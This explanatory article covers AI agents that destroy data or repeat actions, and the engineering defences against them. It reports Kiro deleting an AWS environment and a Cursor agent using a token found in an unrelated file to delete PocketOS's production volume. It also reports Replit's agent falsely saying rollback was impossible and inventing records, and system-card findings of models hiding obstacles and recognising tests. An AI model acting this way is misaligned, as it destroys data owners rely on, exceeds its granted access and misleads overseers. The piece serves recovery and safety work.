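In mid-December 2025, Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business, had a disruption that the Financial Times linked to Kiro, the company's own programming agent. According to The Decoder, four people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that engineers had allowed Kiro to make certain changes. The agent reportedly decided to "delete and recreate the environment", and a system that customers use was interrupted for 13 hours. Employees also described a second incident involving another Amazon agent, Q Developer.

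Amazon replied that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said the event was extremely limited, affecting only AWS Cost Explorer, a service for tracking spending, in one of its 39 regions. Amazon also said that no customer had contacted it about the interruption, and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual action. It still added safeguards, including a requirement that a colleague review access to live systems.

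Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". The Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* reports Amazon's position that the second incident did not affect a "customer facing AWS service". Both statements can be true if the second incident happened outside the services that AWS sells.

The accounts of the December disruption differ mainly in the cause they give. Briefly's *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent's mistake*, a news summary, reports that Kiro normally needs approval from two people, but that the agent had its operator's permissions, which were broader than intended. This permission error would explain how the agent could delete the environment, but not why it did. Amazon's reply neither confirms nor denies the deletion and gives no duration for the disruption.

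Amazon is right that a person with the same permissions could have done the same damage. But deleting and recreating an environment is a tempting plan for an agent, because a declarative description makes recreating it look easy. The new environment would lack any data that existed only in the old one, as with the replacement of the shop's database server, and the service may be down until the controllers finish.

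Narrower permissions or a second person's approval might have stopped the deletion. A rule like STRATUS's, which blocks actions that have no inverse, might also have stopped it. A severity check alone would have come too late, since it measures the damage only after the commands have run. Amazon never released its internal report, according to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*, so outsiders can't tell why recovery took 13 hours or whether engineers had an earlier state to return to.

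## Backups and delayed deletion: recovering destroyed data

A controller can recreate a deleted database server from its description, but not the records the server held. Those can be recovered only if someone has a copy or if the service that accepted the delete command has not yet carried it out. Railway, which hosts programs and databases, provides both backups and delayed deletion, but an agent bypassed both in April 2026.

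### Four protections

With delayed deletion, the service hides the data immediately but erases it only after a waiting period. Cancelling the deletion within that period restores the data. Railway waits 48 hours. If an agent deletes a volume (a virtual disk) at 6 p.m. on a Friday, the period ends at 6 p.m. on Sunday, before anyone is back in the office.

Snapshots last longer. According to Railway's PostgreSQL guide, *Back Up and Restore Postgres*, customers can schedule daily snapshots of a volume, which Railway keeps for six days, weekly ones, which it keeps for one month, and monthly ones, which it keeps for three months. If nobody notices a mistake for two weeks, the daily snapshots from before it are gone, and only a weekly or monthly one will help. Restoring a snapshot also removes all newer ones, so someone who restores one that is older than necessary loses the newer snapshots they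 could have used instead.

Point-in-time recovery can return a database to any moment, not just to the time of a snapshot. PostgreSQL writes every change to a log before it alters its data files, and the method uses that log:

1. A program regularly copies the whole database. This copy is the base backup.
2. It also sends the log to separate storage as the database produces it.
3. To recover, the program loads a base backup from before the mistake and replays the log, stopping just before the mistake.

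The replay cannot skip the bad command, because the later log entries describe changes to the data as that command left it. Brown and Patterson's email store could continue past the mistake because it logged what users had asked for. Railway instead puts the recovered data in a second database beside the live one, and the customer copies back whatever is missing. The recovery window covers about four weeks but cannot reach back before the first base backup, so turning the feature on after an accident will not recover the lost data.

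The fourth protection is a copy that the agent's credentials cannot delete, such as a daily export to another company's storage. The table shows what each protection can restore on Railway.

| What the agent destroys | Delayed deletion of volumes | Volume snapshots | Log replay | Separate copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rows or tables inside the database | Nothing | State at the last snapshot | State just before the mistake | State at the last export |
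| The volume, noticed within 48 hours | Everything | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed |
| The volume, noticed later | Nothing | Nothing, as they go with the volume | Nothing, according to Railway | State at the last export |

A replica is a second server that continuously copies the first. It protects against a broken machine, but it does not belong in the table because it also copies a mistaken deletion within seconds.

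### Recovery point and recovery time

Engineers describe a recovery by its recovery point and recovery time. The recovery point is the latest moment whose data they can restore, so work done between then and the accident is lost. The recovery time is how long the restoration takes. Companies often set a target for each, called the recovery point objective and the recovery time objective.

Suppose the online shop receives 20 orders an hour and backs up its database at 03:00 every day. At 17:00 its agent deletes the current month's orders. The website keeps taking new orders, and someone notices the deletion at 19:00. The database holds 100 gigabytes, the backup loads at 100 megabytes a second, and the log replays changes 20 times as fast as they happened.

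| | Daily backup only | Daily backup and continuous log |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery point | 03:00 | Just before 17:00 |
| Orders lost | 14 hours × 20 = 280 | None |
| Loading the backup | 17 minutes | 17 minutes |
| Replaying 14 hours of log | Not possible | 42 minutes |
| Recovery time | 17 minutes | 59 minutes |

Replaying the log recovers 280 orders and adds 42 minutes to the recovery. Without the log, the shop would have lost almost 480 orders if the agent had destroyed the data just before the next backup. With the log, less frequent base backups lengthen the recovery but do not increase the loss. If base backups were weekly, the replay could take more than eight hours.

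Neither restored database contains the 40 orders that arrived between 17:00 and 19:00. The shop would lose them if it replaced the live database with either one, so it should copy only the deleted orders back. If the agent had destroyed the whole server, the shop would also lose any log entries that had not yet reached the separate storage, perhaps a minute's worth.

These figures are only estimates until someone tries a restore. Railway recommends a regular drill in which the customer loads an export into a scratch database, compares the number of rows in each table with the live database, checks some recent rows, and notes how long the restore took and how old the export was. In Railway's example, the scratch database is on the production server, and the drill ends by deleting that database by name. An agent that typed the wrong name could delete the live database, so running the drill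 on another server is safer.

### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car-rental businesses use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. Its founder, Crane, published his account, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, the day after the deletion, before the data was restored. Abdelwahab gave Railway's account a few days later in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*.

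On Friday 24 April 2026, the programming agent Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a separate setup for testing. A credential did not match, and the agent decided to fix the problem by deleting a Railway volume. It searched for an access token and found one in a file unrelated to the task. It used the token to send Railway a single `volumeDelete` request. The volume held the production database, and by Crane's account the deletion took nine seconds.

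Abdelwahab confirms that the agent found the token on the user's machine and that nobody had asked it to delete a database. He also confirms that Railway's programming interface, which agents and scripts use, carried out the request immediately and offered no way to undo it. Railway's website would have delayed the same deletion by 48 hours.

Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, and says Railway never warned him that the token could do anything else. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed, limited to one workspace, project or environment, but admits that Railway did not make the choice obvious. None of these tokens is limited to one kind of operation, which was one of Crane's complaints. A token limited to the staging environment should have prevented the loss, but one for managing production domains might still have been able to delete the production volume.

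The two accounts differ about the backups. Crane writes that Railway stored them in the same volume as the data, so they disappeared with it, and that the newest backup he could still use was three months old. Abdelwahab writes that the deletion spread to the backups and made them "look unavailable" on the website. Crane's account fits the general rule in Railway's guide that wiping a volume deletes all of its backups. In either account, Crane could not restore the volume's backups himself.

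On Saturday morning, customers arrived to collect cars and the rental businesses had no record of them. Crane restored the three-month-old backup and spent the day helping the businesses reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Some newer customers were missing from the restored database but were still in the payment system, which kept billing them.

Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* describes a 30-hour outage, but in Crane's post, 30 hours is how long he had waited for Railway to tell him whether recovery was possible. By then his customers were working again, with large gaps in their data. On 27 April he announced that Railway had recovered the database. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) calls the recovery apparently complete, and Abdelwahab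 writes that the customer has all its data back. The recovered data would have ended on Friday, so PocketOS would still have had to add the weekend's bookings.

Railway keeps "disaster backups" at another site in case its own hardware or data centre fails, whether or not the customer has set up any backups. Abdelwahab mentions them in this context but doesn't state that the PocketOS data came from one. PocketOS got its data back only because Railway was able and willing to step in. Until then, PocketOS had a recovery point of three months. The recovery took two to three days, and PocketOS lost little or no data from before the deletion.

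Crane is the only source for the description of the original task, the unrelated file, the nine seconds and the harm to customers, though nothing in Railway's account contradicts him. He also published what he calls the agent's confession, in which the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. This is weak evidence of the cause, because a model asked to explain a past action produces a plausible explanation whether or not it is true.

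Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to every deletion made through its API, and it now delays deleting the backups too. If this rule had been in place in April, Crane could have cancelled the deletion within minutes.

### A dropped schema on the same host

A few weeks later, another Railway customer lost a production database and could not get the same help. The customer, docrocket-mad, posted *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup* on the company's forum 20 minutes after the accident, asking for help. `DROP SCHEMA CASCADE` deletes a schema, which is a named group of tables, and everything in it. The tables held the booking, customer and financial records of a children's science education business. It is unclear from the thread whether a person or an agent ran the command.

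The customer had read about PocketOS and asked Railway to check its disaster backups, but was told that the cases were different. In the PocketOS case, the agent had deleted a volume, and volumes are Railway's responsibility. Here the volume was intact and the database had correctly carried out a valid command, so the safeguards did not apply. Only the customer's own backups could help, and the customer had none. But the customer had saved the database's files before restarting anything, and was trying to reconstruct the records from the log.

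Railway delays the deletion of volumes, but no volume had been deleted in this case, so the delay did not apply. An agent with a database password can destroy the same records as an agent with a Railway token, without triggering the delay. The customer suggested that Railway's standard database include a check on destructive commands or an automatic export to other storage.

The shop can build a similar delay into its own database. The agent's delete tool would mark each row with a deletion time instead of removing it, and the website would ignore marked rows. A separate job, with credentials the agent does not have, would erase those rows after 30 days. Until then, clearing the deletion time would restore them. The agent's database account must have no permission to delete rows or drop tables, or the agent could bypass the tool, much as Cursor bypassed Railway's website. The delay is unsuitable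 for data the shop must erase immediately, such as a leaked password.

### Keeping one copy out of the agent's reach

In the PocketOS case, one token gave access to both the data and the backups. Crane's remedy is to keep backups where the same accident cannot destroy them. The storage should belong to a different account, preferably at a different company, and no password or token for it should be on any machine where the agent works. Limiting what the agent is supposed to use is not enough, since Cursor searched for a token nobody had given it.

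The backup program also needs credentials, and because an agent might find them too, they should allow adding copies but not deleting or overwriting them. Railway's guide suggests that the program also remove old exports, which requires permission to delete. Letting the storage service remove them by a fixed rule is safer. The guide's example also creates the storage in the same Railway project as the database, so a token with access to the whole account might reach both. Railway mentions storage outside Railway as an alternative, which looks like the better choice after PocketOS.

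Some storage services can also lock a copy so that nobody, including its owner, can delete it before a set date. The owner cannot shorten this period, even to save money or honour a customer's request for erasure.

### Replit and other reports of permanent loss

In July 2025, Replit's agent deleted a database and said that rollback was impossible. The database was recoverable, but someone had to check the backups instead of accepting the agent's answer. According to eChai Ventures, the agent had also invented thousands of user records. A rollback would not have removed any that it had created before the restore point.

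Replit made several changes within days. The most important for recovery was separating the development database from the one customers used, so that by default an agent could no longer reach live data. Replit also added a one-click restore.

People also report data losses that did not happen. In May 2026 another Railway customer wrote in *The railway agent WIPED my production database volume!* (danniel-porto, 2026) that Railway's own agent had replaced a volume and erased everything on it. Railway's automated reply pointed out that the customer's screenshots showed both changes as "Discarded". The agent had proposed them for review, and Railway had never applied them.

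Reports of three losses from the second half of 2026 are harder to check.

Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, retells a developer's Reddit post from July. The developer had connected Claude Opus 5 directly to the live database of a personal website. The agent ran `prisma migrate diff`, which compares versions of a database's structure. The command needs a disposable database, which it empties first, and the agent gave it the live one. All 22 tables were reset, and two of them disappeared because the agent had used an outdated description of the structure. Part of the content was restored from backups and other sources. The account rests on the developer's word, but the mechanism is plausible, and a rule that allows any command called "diff" would have allowed this one.

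TechRadar's *Do not let programs run commands on your machine* reports that in September Claude Code deleted 48,218 files in 103 seconds. The only source is a Reddit post that its author has since deleted.

In October, the Swedish edition of the television show *The Challenge* lost its finished season a few weeks before broadcast. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* reports that the backup system had failed and that the producers had to re-edit the season from the surviving raw footage. Sources who spoke to the newspaper Aftonbladet blame an AI agent with access to the production server, but the broadcaster TV4 investigated and blamed "the human factor". The loss and the failed backup are well established, but the agent's role is not. Whether a person or an agent deleted the files, a restore drill might have exposed the faulty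 backup in time.

### Restoring records without erasing later ones

A careless repair can do new damage even with a good copy. When Waghmare and Sufi undid the creation of a table by dropping it, they erased a row that another writer had since added. They ran this test in SQLite, a small database that stores everything in one file.

A guard that first checked for later changes did not drop the table, which saved the row in both trials. When there were no later changes, dropping the table restored the database's contents exactly, unless the table had numbered its rows automatically. In that case, SQLite left behind an empty internal table for the counter.

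When a tool changed a value in an existing row, it committed the change before it returned a result, so the database's own rollback command had nothing left to undo. Waghmare and Sufi therefore used a conditional update. For the shop's refund rates, the command might be:

```
UPDATE refund_rates SET rate = 100
WHERE item = 'unopened' AND rate = 90;
```

The agent had changed the rate from 100 to 90, so the last condition keeps the update from overwriting any newer rate. In the experiment, the update also restored the old value in both trials where someone had since edited a different row.

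The evidence is thin, with two trials per situation, but the logic does not depend on SQLite. It fails in one case, when a colleague has reviewed the rate and deliberately saved 90 again. The value then looks like the agent's, so the undo overwrites it. A version number that increases with every write would reveal the colleague's save.

Either method requires the old value. A PwC specialist interviewed by IT Brew recommends making critical changes through a fixed script that writes an "undo file" containing the original state or the exact inverse operation. Storing a conditional command like the one above in that file is safer than storing the old value alone.

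The same care applies when the shop copies its deleted orders back from a restored database. It should add only the orders that are missing from the live database. But orders that a colleague deleted on purpose after the accident are also missing, so the shop has to check the deletions made since then to avoid restoring those orders.

### How often agents destroy data unasked

AI companies now test models for destructive behaviour before release, but none appears to have published how often its agents destroy data without being asked in everyday use. The closest measurement concerns the model from the PocketOS case. *Claude Code*, a web page that summarises Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, describes a test in which Anthropic had models continue recorded programming sessions where an agent had done something destructive. Another model then judged whether their next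 actions were destructive.

In a test built from recorded Opus 4.6 sessions, Opus 4.6 acted destructively about 40 percent of the time and the newer Mythos Preview about 15 percent. The description of a chart in the same document gives somewhat higher ranges, 40 to 48 percent and 18 to 25 percent. Anthropic chose the sessions because they had gone wrong, so the rates in ordinary work must be far lower, but the test is useful for comparing the two models.

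In June 2026, Anthropic rated Mythos 5 slightly behind Mythos Preview in its alignment assessment and reported that Mythos 5 still sometimes took reckless or destructive actions.

The latest figures from OpenAI date from September and cover a wider range of behaviour. In material accompanying OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI states that the model is significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to cause data loss, make unauthorised transactions or get around controls. Tenten, a website for developers, gives the rates of unintended behaviour in OpenAI's test of computer use:

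| | Model alone | With Auto-Review |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 22.0% | 4.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2.4% | 1.8% |

Auto-Review, an automatic check on the agent's actions, prevented about four fifths of the older model's unintended behaviour. It made less difference to the newer model, which had less unintended behaviour even without it. The figures do not show how much of this behaviour involved destroying data.

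*GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays OpenAI's finding that the two models it released in November performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra in most tests of agents' work. But GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising that it was being tested, so its behaviour in tests may be a poorer guide to its behaviour elsewhere. Both new models were also more likely to leave known obstacles out of their reports. If an agent leaves out a deletion, the 48 hours for cancelling it may pass before anyone knows about it.

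## Payments, messages and other effects outside the system

A backup can restore the record of a refund, but not the money, which is now in the customer's account. Once an effect has left the system, the shop can only compensate for it. It therefore helps to hold effects back until the task has passed its checks, and to make sure a network fault doesn't lead the agent to act twice.

### Drafts, queues and delayed sending

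The shop can give its agent a tool that saves emails as drafts, and another that puts refunds in a queue for a separate program to pay at the end of the day. Delayed sending holds a message for perhaps 30 minutes, during which anyone can cancel it. Brown and Patterson's email store used such a delay for its final rejections.

A waiting period helps only if someone reviews the queue in time, so it is safer to release the effects only after a check. In the shop's case, a rule that compares each queued refund with the price paid would have caught all three mistakes before any money moved.

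Delaying an action suits effects at the end of a task, such as payouts and notifications, but is harder when the agent needs the result. An agent can't plan a trip around a flight it hasn't booked, and the last seat may sell while the request waits. Some services let customers make a reservation and confirm it later. In an example from Restate's *Rollback on Failures*, documentation for a platform that runs long tasks reliably, a travel agent reserves a hotel, a flight and a car, and confirms them only if all three are available.

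### Cordon: prepare, validate, commit or abort

*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that sits between an agent and its tools and treats the whole task as one transaction.

1. **Prepare.** The agent works as usual, but Cordon writes its file changes to a shadow copy that only this task can see. Emails and other outgoing requests go into an outbox. Cordon also records which earlier results each action draws on.
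2. **Validate.** Cordon checks the file changes, the outbox and the recorded links together.
3. **Commit or abort.** If the checks succeed, Cordon applies the file changes and releases the outbox. Otherwise it discards both and keeps a record of what happened.

The condition for committing a transaction *T* is

commit(*T*) ⇒ valid(*T*, *Cₜ*) ∧ staged(*E*) ∧ recoverable(*W*, *D*)

Here *Cₜ* is the user's current intent, the agent's authority and the organisation's policy. *E* is the set of external effects, which must all still be in the outbox. *W* and *D* are the local writes and deletions, which Cordon must still be able to reverse.

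Checking a whole task can expose a problem that no single call reveals. Suppose an agent investigating an outage reads logs that contain a secret access key, summarises them and prepares a message to colleagues. Each step is reasonable on its own, but the recorded links connect the key to the summary and the summary to the message, so Cordon can stop the message even if the summary has reworded the secret.

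Releasing the outbox is the weak point, because a crash can come when only three of six messages have been sent. Cordon therefore tracks the status of each message. After a crash, it resends a dispatched message only if it has evidence that the first attempt failed. If the outcome is unclear, it leaves the case for audit or compensation.

Chen, Dong and colleagues tested Cordon with the model DeepSeek-V4-Pro on 45 tasks that each led to a policy violation when the agent ran unprotected. Imitations of existing defences, such as output filters and sandboxes, stopped 14 violations, detected five too late and missed 26. Cordon stopped all 45, but the researchers built the tasks around five kinds of risk that its rules address, which makes the result less impressive. Only two of the five kinds, covering 18 tasks, involve information leaving the system, and none involves a wrong payment.

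Approvals slowed the tasks. In tests where every risky action was approved, the average task took 31.4 seconds with Cordon, including the wait for approval, and 25.6 seconds without it. On ordinary tasks from two other benchmarks, the agent succeeded about as often with Cordon as without it.

Cordon would probably have released the shop's refunds, because the agent had permission to issue them and they leaked nothing. Refund amounts could be checked in the outbox, but someone would still have to write a rule for checking them. Cordon can't hold back effects it can't detect, so it either rejects tools that don't describe their effects or records their use as a violation.

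Sun, Wang and Li (2026) propose the same principle in *Agentic Transaction* for agents that analyse data, with compensating actions for whatever the system can't roll back.

### Sagas

The standard method of compensation comes from database research. Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *SAGAS*, wanted to deal with transactions that run for hours and block everyone else who needs the same records. They proposed splitting such a transaction into steps *T*₁ to *Tₙ*, each of which commits separately and then releases its records. Every step except the last has a compensation, *C*₁ to *Cₙ*₋₁. The system guarantees that one of two sequences will run:

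*T*₁, *T*₂, …, *Tₙ*

*T*₁, *T*₂, …, *Tⱼ*, *Cⱼ*, …, *C*₂, *C*₁, for some *j* from 0 to *n* − 1

In the first, every step succeeds. In the second, the saga stops after step *j*, and the compensations run in reverse order because later steps may depend on earlier ones. The last step needs no compensation because the saga is complete once that step commits.

A compensation also has to preserve later work. If a step reserves an airline seat, its compensation subtracts one from the current number of reservations instead of writing back the old number. *A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions* describes compensations ranging from ordinary undo to repairs designed for one application.

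The saga can also recover forwards, by resuming from a saved point and finishing the missing steps. If the shop had issued three correct refunds and then one email had failed, sending the email later would make more sense than reversing the refunds.

Compensations have to survive a crash, so Garcia-Molina and Salem suggest storing the code for each one in the database before the step that may need it. Because an agent chooses its steps as it goes, its software has to register each compensation during the run. Restate's example adds "cancel hotel" to the list of compensations just before it requests the hotel. The cancellation then also covers a booking that succeeded but whose confirmation never reached the agent.

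### The shop's refunds as a saga

Suppose the three customers paid 50, 80 and 120 euros. The agent refunds each of them 90 percent and emails the first customer before someone notices the mistake.

| Step | What the agent did | Compensation | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| *T*₁ | Refunded €45 of €50 | Pay €5 | The customer waited for the money |
| *T*₂ | Refunded €72 of €80 | Pay €8 | The customer waited for the money |
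| *T*₃ | Refunded €108 of €120 | Pay €12 | The customer waited for the money |
| *T*₄ | Emailed the first customer about the deduction | Send a correction | The customer has read the first email and may have acted on it |

A saga system starts compensations when a step fails, but every step here succeeded, so a person or a check has to trigger them. If the agent had already sent the third email, the saga would be complete, and the shop would also need a compensation for that last step.

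Strict reverse order is also awkward here because the correction would go out before the payment. If the payment then failed, the shop would have sent two wrong emails. Reverse order works well when each compensation removes what its step created, but these compensations add something new, so the shop should make the payment before sending the correction.

As with the airline seats, the first compensation should start from the current records and pay the price minus everything refunded so far. If it always paid 5 euros, a customer who had complained and already been paid the difference by a support worker would receive it twice.

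### GoEX: act first, check afterwards

Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue in *GOEX*, an early proposal for agents, that people often find it easier to judge an action's result than to check the code that will carry it out. Their program, GoEX, therefore lets the agent act and then offers an undo button.

For a request to an outside service, GoEX first looks for the reverse request in a table. If the table has none, a language model writes one, though Patil and colleagues acknowledge that it is not guaranteed to work. GoEX records whether each reversal worked, so that the model should be wrong "at most once" about any given request. Even one failure may be unacceptable for a large payment, so developers can fill in the table themselves and restrict the agent to the requests in it. Even then, the undo needs more than the name of the reverse tool. To delete a Slack message, for instance,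 it must also identify which message to delete.

GoEX can test a model-written undo for databases and files in an isolated container. The model also builds the small test database, so a misunderstanding could affect the action, the undo and the test.

Patil and colleagues accept that nobody can unsend an email once a short window has passed. For such actions they propose "damage confinement", which means limiting the agent's permissions. A user might let the agent read email but not send it, or let it order a pizza, at the risk of a wrong address, but not access a bank account. GoEX implements this crudely, by searching the user's request for the names of services to decide which passwords the agent may use. The paper describes a design and contains no measurements of how often the undo works.

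### SagaLLM and Robust Agent Compensation

*SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) applies sagas to groups of agents. The system pairs each operation with a compensation. A language model plans the whole task in advance and turns the plan into a program, and the system makes a new plan if something unexpected happens.

*Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) leaves planning to the agent and puts recovery in a separate program. RAC logs every tool call. When a call fails, RAC retries it if the fault seems temporary, then looks for another tool that could do the job. If that fails too, it compensates for each logged call in reverse order and adds a report to the agent's context. Developers can specify the compensations in the agent's settings or in the tool's MCP description, with a label such as `x-compensation-tool: cancel_flight`. Otherwise a language model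 chooses them.

Perera and colleagues compared SagaLLM and RAC, using Gemini 2.5 Flash for most tests. In simulated customer service for a telephone company, RAC completed 99 percent of the tasks and SagaLLM completed 2 percent. The benchmark also counts handing the customer to a person as a success, and by that measure SagaLLM succeeded in 100 percent of cases and RAC in 99 percent.

Nearly every run on five planning problems succeeded, but SagaLLM processed 52,000 to 250,000 tokens (units of text) per problem, while RAC processed 9,000 to 33,000. The researchers then added three problems with faults not mentioned in the instructions and ran each problem three times.

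| Problem | Ordinary agent | Agent with recovery instructions | SagaLLM | RAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machines fail temporarily | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Machines fail for good | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| The third of three flight bookings fails, so the first two need cancelling | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 |

The last problem tests compensation most directly. When Perera and colleagues repeated it with GPT-5.4, a stronger model, all four methods failed every time. However, they ran each problem only three times. They also had to repair SagaLLM's published code before it would run, so its developers might have obtained better results.

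A system can also carry out far more compensations than it needs. In an extra run of the second problem without a token limit, SagaLLM made ten new plans and carried out about 34,000 unnecessary compensations before giving up. This wastes computing time in a simulation, but it could cause thousands of cancellations with a real booking service.

A more basic weakness of RAC is that it treats a tool as having no side effects if it finds no compensation for it. Perera and colleagues chose this so that harmless tools, such as one that prints text, would not block a rollback. But the tools without a compensation include the most dangerous ones, so RAC could treat a sent email like printed text and report a complete rollback. Waghmare and Sufi's classifier instead treats an unknown tool as irreversible, which is much safer for anything that reaches outsiders.

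### When the reply never arrives

RAC first responds to a temporary fault by retrying, which is safe only if the failed call had no effect. Suppose the agent asks the payment service to refund 50 euros. The service makes the payment, but the connection breaks before its reply arrives, a fault called a lost acknowledgement. The agent gets the same timeout as if the request had been lost on the way. The customer may receive 100 euros if the agent tries again, or nothing if it gives up.

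An idempotency key lets an agent safely retry a payment request. The key is a label, such as `order-1042-refund`, that the agent sends with the request and the service stores with the result. If a second request arrives with the same key, the service returns the stored result without paying again. The payment company Stripe also rejects a repeated key if the payment details have changed.

The key has to stay the same across retries, which depends on how the software constructs it. Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, calculate it from four items:

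*k* = hash(agent, type of action, content, time period)

A hash is a short code computed from data, and the same data always produce the same code. But if a time period ends between the first attempt and the retry, the key changes and no longer prevents a duplicate. Rewording an email between attempts also changes the key. If the key leaves out the time, two intended payments of the same amount to the same person would share a key, and the second would never happen. A key based on the order number and the purpose avoids both problems. The later payment of the missing 5 euros would have its own key, `order-1042-correction`.

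If a service doesn't accept keys, the agent can check whether the payment exists before retrying. Mansoor, Phadke and Rana note that this leaves a small window for duplicates, such as when two retries run at once.

### UndoBench: the same task with and without a fault

Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *UndoBench*, measured how well agents recover from lost acknowledgements. They ran each task twice from the same starting conditions, once normally and once with a fault. An agent that fails both times may simply be unable to do the task, so their main measure counts only the pairs in which the normal run succeeded:

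recovery rate = P(success with the fault | success without it)

The main study used 12 workflows, including a subscription renewal, a bank transfer and an urgent alert to staff. It tested two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.2 3B, in 2,880 pairs of runs. The agents succeeded in 83.5 percent of the normal runs. When the service acted but its reply was lost, they recovered in 46.7 percent of eligible pairs.

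Naive retry, which repeats a failed call up to three times, produced a duplicate effect in 53.3 percent of the trials. This figure depends heavily on the choice of workflows. In five of the 12 workflows, nothing prevented a repeated call from taking effect, and every trial produced a duplicate. In others, the database or service rejected the repeated call.

Adding idempotency keys raised the recovery rate from 42.8 to 53.5 percent, though with only 12 workflows the gain may be due to chance. Only three of the services recognised the keys, and the keys made no difference with the others. Among those three, recovery rose from 40 to 100 percent for the subscription renewal and from 65 to 100 percent for the bank transfer. A local journal of the agent's calls barely helped, since it couldn't show whether the service had acted.

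Two newer commercial models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2, did no better. Both succeeded in about 80 percent of normal runs, but with naive retry they recovered in only 21 and 22 percent of the pairs that counted. Duplicates appeared in 66 percent of Gemini's trials and 51 percent of GLM's. When Sah and colleagues made all 12 services recognise keys, the two models' combined recovery rate rose to 97.2 percent and the duplicates disappeared. Most of the 21 remaining failures came from errors connecting to the model, before the agent had called any tool.

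The timing of the fault also affects recovery. The table shows the two commercial models' recovery rates on the four workflows that the researchers could interrupt at all three points.

| Recovery method | Before the change | Halfway through | After the change, with the reply lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive retry | 77% | 0% | 43% |
| Retry with keys, where supported | 77% | 0% | 46% |
| Check first, then retry if needed | 77% | 26% | 75% |

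A retry is harmless if the fault occurs before anything has changed. A fault halfway through a change is the hardest to repair. Checking before retrying helped in only one workflow, where the agent found that a new version of a program was already running and only had to direct traffic to it. In another, Git had left behind a lock file that blocked further commands, and the recovery method had no way to remove it. In a third, the service's ordinary status check didn't show a partial upload. An agent therefore needs both a way to see the half-finished state and a tool that can repair it.

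### Requests still on their way

The software around the model performs naive retries, so UndoBench's duplicates do not show what a model would choose to do. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) let the models decide. It ran nine models through 25,930 simulated tasks and, in most of the tests, instructed them to perform every action exactly once.

The six strongest models duplicated an action in 0.5 percent of the cases with a lost acknowledgement, because they looked up the result before trying again. Two weaker models duplicated one in 18 percent. In one of Li's experiments, Gemini 3.8 Flash, which appears in both studies, had a duplicate rate across all faults of 26 percent when the model decided what to do after a fault and 49 percent when the software retried automatically. Automatic retries are therefore a poor default for any tool whose action isn't safe to repeat.

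The strongest models did much worse when the request was delayed instead of lost. In 56 percent of cases, the agent saw a timeout, looked for the payment, found nothing and sent another, and then the first request went through. When the network delivered one request twice without any error, the rate was 74 percent.

Li proves that checking alone cannot solve the problem of delayed requests. Suppose a request times out at time *t*₀, and completed actions appear in the service's records after a delay *λ*.

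1. If the request was lost, an agent that always finishes the task must send it again by some time *t*₀ + *T*.
2. Now suppose the request was only delayed and takes effect at *t*₀ + *δ*, where *δ* is greater than *T* + *λ*.
3. Until after *t*₀ + *T*, everything the agent can observe is the same in both cases, so it sends the request again.
4. The original request then takes effect as well, and there are two payments.

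If the service guarantees that no request takes longer than *Δ*, the agent can wait until *t*₀ + *Δ* + *λ* and then check. This worked when every delay was 90 seconds. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours and the rule was to wait an hour, the action happened exactly once in only 84 percent of cases, and tasks took 50 minutes on average. When every service supported keys and software attached them automatically, the action happened exactly once in 94 percent of cases, and tasks took a minute and a half.

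The remaining duplicates came from agents that left the key out of the first attempt or changed it for the retry. The software that runs the agent should therefore create one key for each intended action and reuse it for every retry, whatever key the model supplies.

AI agents can duplicate more actions when they have an unreliable way to check whether an action went through than when they have none. The strongest models duplicated 28 to 31 percent of actions that they could look up but not protect with an idempotency key, and 13 percent of those that they could not look up at all. Without a lookup, they usually asked a simulated human operator, who knew what had happened. They relied on the lookup when there was one, even though it could not show requests still in transit.

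### When the compensation fails

A compensation is also an action, so it can fail in the same ways. If the shop's extra payment of 12 euros times out and the software sends it again, the customer may receive 24 euros. Restate advises developers to make compensations safe to repeat and to allow for cases where the booking or record no longer exists.

If a compensating action fails temporarily, the software can keep retrying it. Garcia-Molina and Salem at first assume that only a system failure can interrupt a compensating action, and they treat errors in its code separately. But some compensating actions can never succeed, for example because the customer has closed the account or the hotel refuses to cancel the booking.

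RAC's published pseudocode stops the rollback at the first compensation that fails and reports the error to the user. For the shop, a problem with the third customer's account would leave the other two without their money. Since the three payments don't depend on each other, the shop should carry on with the rest and give the failed one to a named employee, with a record of the amount owed. Sah and colleagues list faults during compensation as possible failures but did not test them, so their recovery rates don't cover this case.

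### Who bears the cost

Waghmare and Sufi's class R2 requires an outcome that the system's owner accepts as equivalent, but the customer might not accept it. If the agent charges someone 300 euros twice and the shop returns the second payment five days later, the shop's accounts balance, but the customer was 300 euros short for five days and may have paid an overdraft fee. Li counts a duplicate even when the agent later reverses it, because "a refunded double charge was still charged".

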